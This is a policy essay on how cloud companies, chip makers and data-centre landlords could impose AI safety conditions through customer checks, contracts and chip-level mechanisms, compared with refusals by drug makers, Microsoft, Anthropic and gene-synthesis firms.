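Banks must establish who their customers are before opening an account, a duty known as "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed the same duty for companies that rent out large amounts of compute. These providers would verify customers' identities, keep records, look for fraud and report high-risk customers to the Commerce Department. The government could then tell providers to deny access to particular customers.

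The authors preferred controls on rented compute to controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. They opposed a complete ban on renting to Chinese customers because they thought it would cost American cloud companies business and push China towards its own technology.

The checks would apply only above a threshold of total computing operations, so small customers would be unaffected. A cloud company can estimate that total from the chip-hours it bills. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 35 million chip-hours. A developer could get that many by renting 12 million hours from each of three clouds, and each cloud would see too little use to apply the checks. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to cooperate, and asked the government to explain how providers could share information without breaking antitrust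 law.

They also wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as in the earlier estimate, a model that needs 35 million chip-hours this year will need about 6 million next year.

Part of the scheme soon became policy. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those that trained very capable models. The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, but it hadn't finalised them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Customer checks then returned as a way to enforce export controls. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a February report from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that carrying out the bill to restrict remote access would require more of these checks. November's rule on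 remote access also requires more checks, since a supplier has to find out whether a data centre's tenants have a Chinese parent, but it gives the supplier no reason to ask what the tenants are training.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave cloud companies a larger role. They compared them to airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding when the rules require it. In their scheme a cloud company would do four jobs:

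- Secure: protect the building, the network and the customer's model weights from thieves.
- Record: keep high-level data on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a model after an accident.
- Verify: check customers' identities and some of what they report, such as the size of a training run.
- Enforce: limit or end access for a customer that breaks the rules.

The paper examined what a cloud company can verify without reading its customers' code or data. The company can probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell a large training run from inference and to estimate the compute used. But it can't tell what data the developer trained on. It also can't tell whether the developer ran a particular safety test, which is the fact a safety condition mostly depends on.

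The paper expresses the hope that "confidential computing" will eventually close the gap. A chip with this feature runs a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read, and signs a statement of what it ran. A developer could use it to prove that it had run an agreed test on a particular model without showing the cloud company the test or the model. That still wouldn't prove that the developer had tried hard to bring out the model's dangerous abilities, or that it had acted on the result.

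Heim and colleagues also insisted that the rules cover compute a company provides to itself. Otherwise, Google could check Anthropic's training runs on TPUs while nobody checked Google's own training runs for Gemini. The American programme they had hoped to expand ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked, and the government has not required cloud providers to verify or enforce safety rules since.

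### A condition in plain words

To work, a condition of sale has to state what the developer must do, how the seller will know it was done, who settles disputes and what happens after a breach. It also has to bind anyone who gets the chips from the original buyer, since customers can pass chips to companies the seller won't supply. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose chips it struggled to count, on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from Nvidia's other customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

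An invented contract might contain these terms:

1. Before the developer releases a new model, or uses it for its own research, an outside evaluator from an agreed list has 60 days to test it for dangerous abilities. The developer publishes a summary of the results before release.
2. The evaluator sends the seller a signed certificate that lists the tests, the dates and the model's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its weights. The seller doesn't see the model.
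3. If the two sides disagree about a breach, a panel of three experts decides within 30 days. Each side picks one expert, and those two pick the third. None of them may have a financial interest in either company.
4. After a breach, the developer has 14 days to withdraw the model and resume the test. If it doesn't, the seller delays its next delivery by two months. After a second breach, the seller may cancel all future orders. Chips already delivered keep running.
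5. The developer may not resell the chips, or rent large numbers of them to another frontier developer, unless the new user accepts the same terms. Cloud companies that buy from the seller must pass the terms on to their largest tenants.

The contract is much more precise than Musk's claimed right to reclaim a data centre from an AI company that harms humanity. But it only requires the developer to test its model, and the model doesn't have to pass. A stricter version could forbid release until the evaluator was satisfied with the safeguards, though fewer developers would sign it.

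### An invented breach

Suppose the developer from the earlier examples has signed. It has another $4 billion order on the way, and each month of delay costs it $0.3 billion. A competitor announces a strong new model, so the developer stops its own test after 20 days and releases its model. That saves it 40 days, worth $0.4 billion.

The seller notices at once, because the model is on sale and no certificate has arrived. The developer argues that the model isn't "new" because it updates one that has already been through testing. The contract above doesn't define "new", so the panel has to. A different fingerprint doesn't prove that the model is new, since any change to the weights alters the fingerprint. The panel asks the evaluator to compare the two models, learns that the later one is far better at finding security flaws, and rules that it is new. The developer refuses to withdraw it.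 The seller then delays the next delivery by two months, which costs the developer $0.6 billion and leaves it $0.2 billion worse off overall than if it had kept to the contract.

That result depends on the seller finding out. With a gain of $0.4 billion and a penalty of $0.6 billion, the chance of detection and punishment has to be above two-thirds to deter cheating. The chance is easily that high for public releases, but it might not be for research use inside the company. If the seller has a one-in-five chance of discovering that the developer has put an untested model to work on its own research, the expected penalty is $0.12 billion, less than the developer gains by cheating.

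The penalty also has to be smaller than the developer's loss from changing suppliers. If a close rival has entered the market since the developer signed, the developer can move its order to that rival at a cost of $0.38 billion. It would switch rather than accept a $0.6 billion delay, and the early release would still leave it slightly ahead after the cost of switching.

A deposit would solve this problem. The seller could add $0.6 billion to the price of the order and refund it on receiving the certificate, so a developer that broke the contract would already have paid. Courts are also less likely to reject a deposit than a fine. American courts generally don't enforce a contract payment set to punish a breach rather than to cover the seller's estimated loss, and a chip company loses almost nothing when a customer skips a safety test. The deposit would be part of the price, although a court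 could still treat it as a penalty if the seller worded the contract badly.

The seller may not want to enforce the contract. It would rather deliver on time and get paid, especially when there is a glut of chips, and it could excuse the developer by agreeing that the model wasn't new. Letting the evaluator bring a case to the panel would make this harder. Publishing each certificate would also help, since customers that had waited their 60 days would see which others hadn't.

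### State laws as a ready-made standard

A chip seller could base its safety conditions on state laws instead of writing its own standard. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

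Requiring developers to obey the law as a condition of sale can be useful because the legal penalties are tiny for companies of this size. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. The hypothetical developer loses $10 million for each day of delay, so a seller that responded to a violation by delaying one delivery by a month would cost it $300 million, or 300 times the maximum first fine.

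A contract could also extend the standard to developers the laws don't cover. New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but a start-up with a very capable model may earn far less. California's law covers only developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan has said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer, so that threshold is quickly going out of date.

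These laws are weak as a standard because they mostly let the developer decide the content of its safety rules. California requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, but the company can write one that is easy to follow, or revise it later, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. A seller that wanted more than honesty about a developer's own rules would have to add a minimum requirement, such as the 60-day test.

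A seller would also have trouble getting evidence. California keeps incident reports confidential, so the seller would have to ask the developer for copies. The Illinois audits would be more useful, because the seller could ask for the auditor's report instead of designing its own certificate. But the seller would have to wait until 2028 for the first audits, and an annual audit might come many months after a hurried release.

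### What a seller can see and what it can switch off

Hardware companies differ in how much they know about a customer and in what they can do after a breach.

| Supplier | What it normally sees | What it can do after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The buyer and the delivery address | Delay or refuse future orders, software and support |
| Cloud company | The customer, the number of chips, the hours and often whether the work is training or inference | Suspend the customer's access |
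| Data-centre landlord | The tenant, the equipment brought in and the power used | Cut the power, cooling or network |

A chip maker knows the least about how its chips are used. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he also said he couldn't be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. If a chip maker doesn't know which country its chips are in, it can't know which models they are used to train.

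A cloud company knows far more than a chipmaker about how chips are used, but the most useful distinction it can make, between training and inference, may be getting harder to draw. A traditional training run keeps its chips steadily busy for weeks, whereas the load from inference rises and falls with the number of users. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, so a large part of a training run consists of running the model, which a cloud company could mistake for customer use.

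A landlord that owns only the building sees less than a cloud company, though it could notice from the power bill that a tenant's machines had started running at full load. Its main remedy is to switch off the building, which would stop a dangerous training run but also everything else there, including services that hospitals or banks might be using. A landlord would hesitate to do that over a missing certificate, which is one reason the draft contract relies on delayed deliveries.

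None of the three can see whether the developer tested its model. They would have to rely on the evaluator for that, but could use their own records to check the developer's account. If a developer reported no new models for a year while its cloud company billed it for 35 million chip-hours of training, the panel would have reason to ask what the developer had been training.

### Checks built into the chip

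Some researchers want chips to supply more of the evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how hardware could report verifiable facts about training, including where the chips are, how they are connected and how much compute a developer has used. The paper draws on a workshop of specialists from several fields and concentrates on open engineering questions.

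The simplest mechanism checks a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres from the server. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but only a copied key can make it look closer.

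In practice, location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but not to tell which of two neighbouring data centres holds a chip, or to reliably tell Singapore from the Malaysian sites less than 20 miles away. For a safety condition, location would mainly help to enforce the duty not to resell.

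A usage report would be more informative. The chip would count its operations and sign the total, so the chip maker would learn roughly what a cloud company already knows. Reports on how chips are connected could also help, because the largest training runs need fast links among thousands of chips. Such reports could reveal a large run that a developer had split among several clouds, if someone collected the figures from all of them.

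An expiring licence would increase the seller's leverage the most. The chip would need a new digital permit every few months, or after a set number of operations, and would slow down or stop without one. A chip maker could then withdraw compute it had already sold, much as a cloud company can. In the hypothetical breach, the developer could lose the use of its existing chips as well as its next delivery, so moving the new order to a rival would no longer protect it.

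The same feature makes the licence dangerous. Anyone who stole the signing key could disable thousands of data centres or run chips that should have stopped. A government could order the chip maker to turn off a foreign country's AI, and the chip maker could use an alleged safety breach to raise prices. Buyers would pay less for a chip that might stop working, and some would choose a competitor's. Anyone who owns a chip can also take it apart in private, so engineers would have to make the counter, clock and key resist tampering for years.

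### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

Congress is close to requiring the mildest of these mechanisms. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location checks on advanced AI chips before export. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed acceptable methods, including regular inspections, certificates from an American company in control of the chips, and messages from a trusted server. A later text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) gave the department a year after the law's passage to impose the requirement, limited it to technology already feasible at that point, and required exporters to notify the government.

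The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July it was heading for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The House's final version of the defence bill now includes it, along with two other export-control measures. Congress had not passed the package by December 9 but was on track to do so within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

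Nvidia's main public objection has been to remote control. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a built-in way to disable chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. He accepted software that customers knew about and chose to run. His argument is strong against a licence that expires but weaker against a location check, which reports where a chip is and can't turn it off. Foreign buyers may not believe that a location check is so limited, however. A few days before Reber's post, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20.

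The industry also objected that tracking might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could track the chips. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review report.

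On November 30, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that confirms the identity and location of its chips for government audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, less than half the number in Colossus 1. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Nvidia said the requirement was meant to combat smuggling, so it illustrates how a seller can impose terms but is not evidence that Nvidia is concerned about AI safety.

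Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which resells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, said "by all means, we're going to do it" if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help get orders approved, though he worried that new compliance work would slow down honest customers (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Fleet Intelligence is free and delays nothing, but a 60-day test costs the invented developer $0.6 billion, so his answer is weak evidence of how a frontier developer would respond to such a test.

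### One seller's condition compared with a law

A seller can impose a condition on customers in dozens of countries at once, without a treaty or a vote. Nvidia announced its location requirement in a press release, while the Chip Security Act has been in Congress for 19 months. But a seller's condition applies only to its own chips, whereas an American law could cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. American export law already covers chips that Taiwanese factories make with American technology. It gives the US little control over Huawei's chips, which Chinese developers could still buy.

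The law's wider reach matters mainly because it would bind the seller's close rivals too, so a developer couldn't avoid a testing rule by buying from one of them. Sellers that obey a law also don't risk the boycott case they might face if they agreed on the rule among themselves.

A law also has more legitimacy than a chip company's own conditions of sale, at least within the country that passes it. Legislators answer to voters, and a developer can challenge a decision in court. Nobody elected Nvidia or Google to decide which AI research is safe, and both have their own models to protect. The law's advantage is smaller abroad. French or Indian developers have no vote in American elections, and they might prefer a published contract with a neutral panel to a licence from the Commerce Department. Capacity presented the worldwide approval plan as a problem for other countries' digital sovereignty.

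Laws also have to be enforced, and the seller may still be the one enforcing them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought that the Megaspeed case showed the risk of leaving private companies to enforce export controls, since they lose sales when they scrutinize customers too closely. A safety law that relied on chip makers to report their best customers would have the same weakness. But a law would let the government fine a seller that ignored a breach, while nobody can punish a seller for failing to enforce a condition it set itself.

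Recent American government rules have not always lasted longer than company promises. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months and the Diffusion Rule lasted four, while Anthropic's voluntary promise to pause lasted 29. The president issued the order and an agency wrote the rule, so the next administration could drop both without Congress. A statute is harder to repeal, so the Chip Security Act would be a firmer commitment to location checks than Nvidia's own requirement.

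A seller could gain some of the law's advantages before Congress acts. It could sell only to developers that publish the framework California requires, wherever they are based. It could use its own list of evaluators until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, then accept the auditor's report and no longer choose who does the evaluation. If rival sellers independently decided to ask for the same report, a developer that refused to provide one would have fewer sellers to buy from.

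## Refusals by other suppliers: execution drugs, cloud services, AI models and synthetic DNA

Hardly any seller of AI chips has refused a customer on safety grounds, so the best evidence about such refusals comes from other suppliers. Drug companies have barred the use of their products in executions, Microsoft has cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit, Anthropic has turned down the US Defense Department, and DNA synthesis companies screen their customers. All of them objected to what a buyer might do with the product. The outcome depended largely on how quickly the buyer could replace it.

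### Execution drugs

American states carry out most executions by lethal injection, using drugs developed for ordinary medicine. For decades the usual anaesthetic was sodium thiopental. Hospira, its only American manufacturer, planned to move production to Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would reach executioners. Hospira abandoned the drug in January 2011. Many states switched to pentobarbital, a sedative that doctors use to treat severe seizures, and bought it from the Danish company Lundbeck.

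Lundbeck opposed this use but said at first that it couldn't control what distributors did with the drug. In July 2011, after months of pressure from campaigners, it began reviewing every order and refusing those from prisons in states that carried out lethal injections. Other buyers had to sign a statement that they wouldn't resell the drug without Lundbeck's written permission. Lundbeck sold the product that December to a company that agreed to keep the restrictions. The European Union also began to require a permit to export such drugs.

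Pfizer, which had acquired Hospira, announced similar controls on seven drugs in May 2016. According to the campaign group Reprieve, this closed the last open-market source of drugs for executions, because about 25 approved manufacturers had now blocked that use.

The states found several ways around the refusals:

- Other drugs: Florida began using the sedative midazolam in 2013 and other states followed. Several of the executions went badly wrong, including one in Arizona that took almost two hours.
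- Compounding pharmacies: these small businesses mix drugs to order and face lighter regulation than manufacturers. Texas has relied on compounded pentobarbital since 2013.
- Secrecy: many states passed laws that hide their suppliers' names, so campaigners and manufacturers can't tell whom to press.
- Nitrogen: Alabama first killed a prisoner by making him breathe pure nitrogen in January 2024. Some industrial gas companies have refused to supply it for this purpose, but nitrogen makes up 78% of the air and many companies sell it.

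Resale rules also did not always stop states from getting drugs for executions. In 2017, Arkansas scheduled eight executions in 11 days because its midazolam was about to expire, and carried out four. The distributor McKesson sued, saying the state had obtained one of Pfizer's drugs by letting McKesson think it was for medical use. McKesson had refunded the money, but Arkansas kept the drug.

The table gives the number of executions each year.

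| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2016 | 20 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2017 | 23 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2019 | 22 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2020 | 17 | 2026 | About 39 by November 20 |

The last figure comes from *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026), which reported 153 executions from the start of 2022 to November 20, 2026. Of these, 114 took place in the four complete years, 2022 through 2025.

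Executions fell by more than half between 2011 and 2016, but the refusals can explain only part of the fall. Executions had been falling since 1999, when there were 98, and juries were handing down fewer death sentences. Comparing states shows the effect of the refusals more clearly. South Carolina executed nobody between 2011 and 2024, largely because it couldn't get the drugs. It passed a secrecy law in 2023, obtained pentobarbital within months and resumed executions a year later. Texas hardly paused its executions because it found a pharmacy to supply it early on.

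There were more executions in 2025 than in the year Lundbeck acted. Florida accounted for much of the increase, with 19 in 2025 and 13 of the first 23 in 2026, according to Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida’s Outlier Status* (2026). A state determined to carry out executions can apparently get what it needs, though it may pay a lot. Indiana's governor, Mike Braun, said in 2025 that pentobarbital cost the state up to $300,000 a dose and expired after 90 days. Indiana executed Jeffrey Weisheit in November 2026, although his lawyers and a group of legislators had asked for a delay over concerns about the drug's supplier, according to Death Penalty Information Center's *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers* (2026).

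The refusals therefore delayed some executions by years and made others more expensive. They also pushed states towards drugs and suppliers that are harder for outsiders to check. A chip seller could have the same problem if a developer it refused moved to a cloud company that doesn't vet its customers.

Threats to a state's other medical supplies had more effect. In 2013, Missouri planned to execute a prisoner with propofol, the most common anaesthetic in American hospitals. Most of the supply came from Europe, and the German manufacturer Fresenius Kabi warned that the execution could lead the EU to restrict exports, which would have affected millions of patients. Missouri's governor called off the execution, but less than six weeks later the state executed another prisoner with a different drug, compounded pentobarbital. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, has repeatedly postponed executions,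 saying that drug companies might stop supplying the state's hospitals and other public services if it used their products to kill prisoners. Ohio's last execution was in 2018.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit had reportedly been collecting millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

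After protests by its employees, Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own computers or on other companies' clouds. After the August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second investigation.

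On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the investigation had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The investigators had used Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, but not the customer's data, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get.

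A cloud company can see more of how customers use its products than a chip maker can, but Microsoft could tell only that a military customer was storing an enormous amount of data and running AI on it. It had to learn from outsiders that the data consisted of civilians' phone calls. A cloud company would probably also depend on whistleblowers and journalists to find out whether a developer had skipped a safety test.

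The Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon didn't comment. Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article, which was more than enough time for a customer that only needed to copy files to another company's computers.

Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military continued, and Smith said that the company's cybersecurity work in the region was unaffected. There is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped. The decision made some extra work for the unit, and it made Microsoft's terms of service more believable to other customers. Microsoft's motives were probably mixed, since it acted after months of protests and bad publicity, but it had a commercial incentive to keep the unit as a customer.

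A buyer can also negotiate protection from refusal into its contract. In October 2025, The Guardian reported that Israel's $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon, known as Project Nimbus, forbids the companies from cutting off government users, even those who break the companies' terms of service. If the report is accurate, Israel had protected itself in that contract against the kind of refusal Microsoft later made. A frontier developer with several suppliers competing for its business could ask for a similar clause.

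### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's Claude became available to American defence and intelligence agencies in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI chooses and attacks targets without human control.

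In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label.

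OpenAI had a replacement deal that night. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) is timestamped 10:12 p.m. in Washington, about five hours after the deadline. Hegseth had told Anthropic's representatives that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". In terms of the leverage model, he was saying that Anthropic had very little leverage because the department could easily replace it.

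#### The two sides' reasons

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Government agencies can lawfully buy a great deal of information about Americans, and AI could combine it on a scale no human staff could manage, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't rule out the surveillance Anthropic feared. Amodei offered to help the department switch suppliers if it didn't want Claude on these terms.

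The department mainly argued that elected officials and military commanders should decide how to use weapons, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, added that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic said the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to that use of Claude.

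Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the department's case for a think tank that had supported it in court. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of its product when military operations depend on that supplier. This is a reasonable concern about any supplier that can switch something off, but it applies less to Claude than it would to a rented service. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model it had already delivered. Its two restrictions were only contractual, and it could affect what the department used mainly by training the next version differently.

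#### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. But its contract allows the Department of War to use its models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so under the original wording the limit depends mostly on rules the government writes. OpenAI responds in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the contract refers to those rules as they stood at the time, and that later changes to them won't loosen it.

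OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the models. It runs them only in the cloud and not on weapons or other devices, keeps its own safety filters in place, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the department. OpenAI can therefore check some uses itself, which Anthropic couldn't. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. A supplier that cared about these uses would want both Anthropic's firmer prohibitions and OpenAI's better means of noticing a breach.

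Three days after the deadline, OpenAI and the department added a clause against deliberately using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. Anthropic had been asking for this kind of protection. The public dispute may well have helped OpenAI get the clause, in which case Anthropic's refusal had some effect on its competitor's contract. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be labelled a supply-chain risk and asked it to offer other developers the same terms.

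On May 1, the department signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection AI for "lawful operational use" of their AI on its classified networks, DW reported. All but OpenAI and Reflection AI rent compute to Anthropic or make chips it uses. None of these five is publicly known to have made its participation depend on Anthropic's restrictions.

The department signed a contract with OpenAI much faster than it replaced Claude. In March, it ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In September, it was still moving classified work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It had stopped using Claude by October 5 (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing a BBC story). The removal took longer than planned because Claude was built into many systems, including the Maven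 Smart System, which the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. Anthropic thus had more leverage than the speed of OpenAI's deal suggests, but the department was willing to switch anyway.

#### The court rulings

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and courts have ruled differently on them. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law at issue covers sabotage by an adversary, and that the government had no good reason to expect sabotage. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the same restrictions were in force, and a day after the formal designation, Michael had written that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

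In a second order on February 27, Hegseth barred all contractors, suppliers and partners of the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military, so the order, read literally, would have required them to stop renting compute to Anthropic. The government would have used the hardware companies' choice of customers to punish a developer for keeping two safety restrictions. Lin suspended the order in March and found in August that Hegseth had no legal authority to give it.

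On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law, the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law defines risk more broadly, and the majority held that a supplier can pose such a risk without any bad intention. It accepted that Anthropic can't reach into a deployed model, but reasoned that the department needs new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. It rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

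After an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

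The majority's reading would cause problems for some chip designs that researchers have proposed. If a supplier is a risk because it could alter a product so that it stops working, a company selling chips with expiring licences fits that description better than Anthropic does. Such a company might lose military customers, or have to sell them chips without the expiring licence.

#### What the refusal cost

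The contract would have brought Anthropic at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of its annual sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of retaliatory measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the label, and one partner switched to another company's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

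Anthropic survived this comfortably and went public in November. It kept its own models out of uses it considered unsafe, at least formally. But the department still demanded that models be available for all lawful uses, and it obtained them from other companies on those terms. A chip seller that refused the American government would face similar pressure, and the Defense Production Act might be easier to use against it. The government already uses that law to put its own orders for goods ahead of other customers'.

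### Companies that make DNA

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. Almost all customers are ordinary researchers, but someone could try to order part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin. In 2009, several leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a minimum set of checks. Members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate purpose. If a sequence raises concern, a specialist looks at the order and may ask the customer about it. The company can then refuse the order and tell the authorities.

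The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. A single chip company's safety policy would cover a much smaller share of the chip market, except perhaps Nvidia's. The members reached this coverage without a law, partly because an attack using synthetic DNA from any company would hurt them all, and partly because screening rarely loses them a valuable customer. The arrangement also avoids much of the competition-law risk of a joint standard, since members agree on how to check orders and aren't trying to exclude a rival.

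Members pay for screening software and specialists' time, and screening delays honest customers' orders. The cost bothers members because it takes up a growing share of the price of DNA, which has become much cheaper over the past two decades while specialists' time hasn't. Suppose that the software flags one order in 20, and that a specialist who costs $80 an hour spends half an hour on each flagged order. The company pays $40 per flagged order, or an average of $2 per order overall. That is 0.2% of a $1,000 order but 4% of a $50 one. Free screening software from non-profit groups has reduced the cost of flagging orders but not of having specialists review them.

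A company outside the consortium can skip these costs and offer lower prices and faster delivery. Some non-members do screen, and some members do more than the minimum, but customers can't always tell which ones. Laboratories can also buy desktop machines that make DNA, so their makers have to decide whom to sell to and what the machines should check. Screening software needs regular updates because AI can design sequences that differ from anything in a database. Researchers led by Microsoft found that the software could miss such sequences, worked with screening companies to reduce the problem, and published their results in *Science* in October 2025.

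Screening 80% of the synthetic DNA supply gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker needs very little DNA and would look for a supplier that doesn't screen. A frontier AI developer that wanted to avoid a safety condition on chip sales would have a harder time. It needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and suppliers with a fifth of the market might not have that many to spare. If chip companies with 80% of output applied the same safety condition, they could therefore slow a careless developer considerably.

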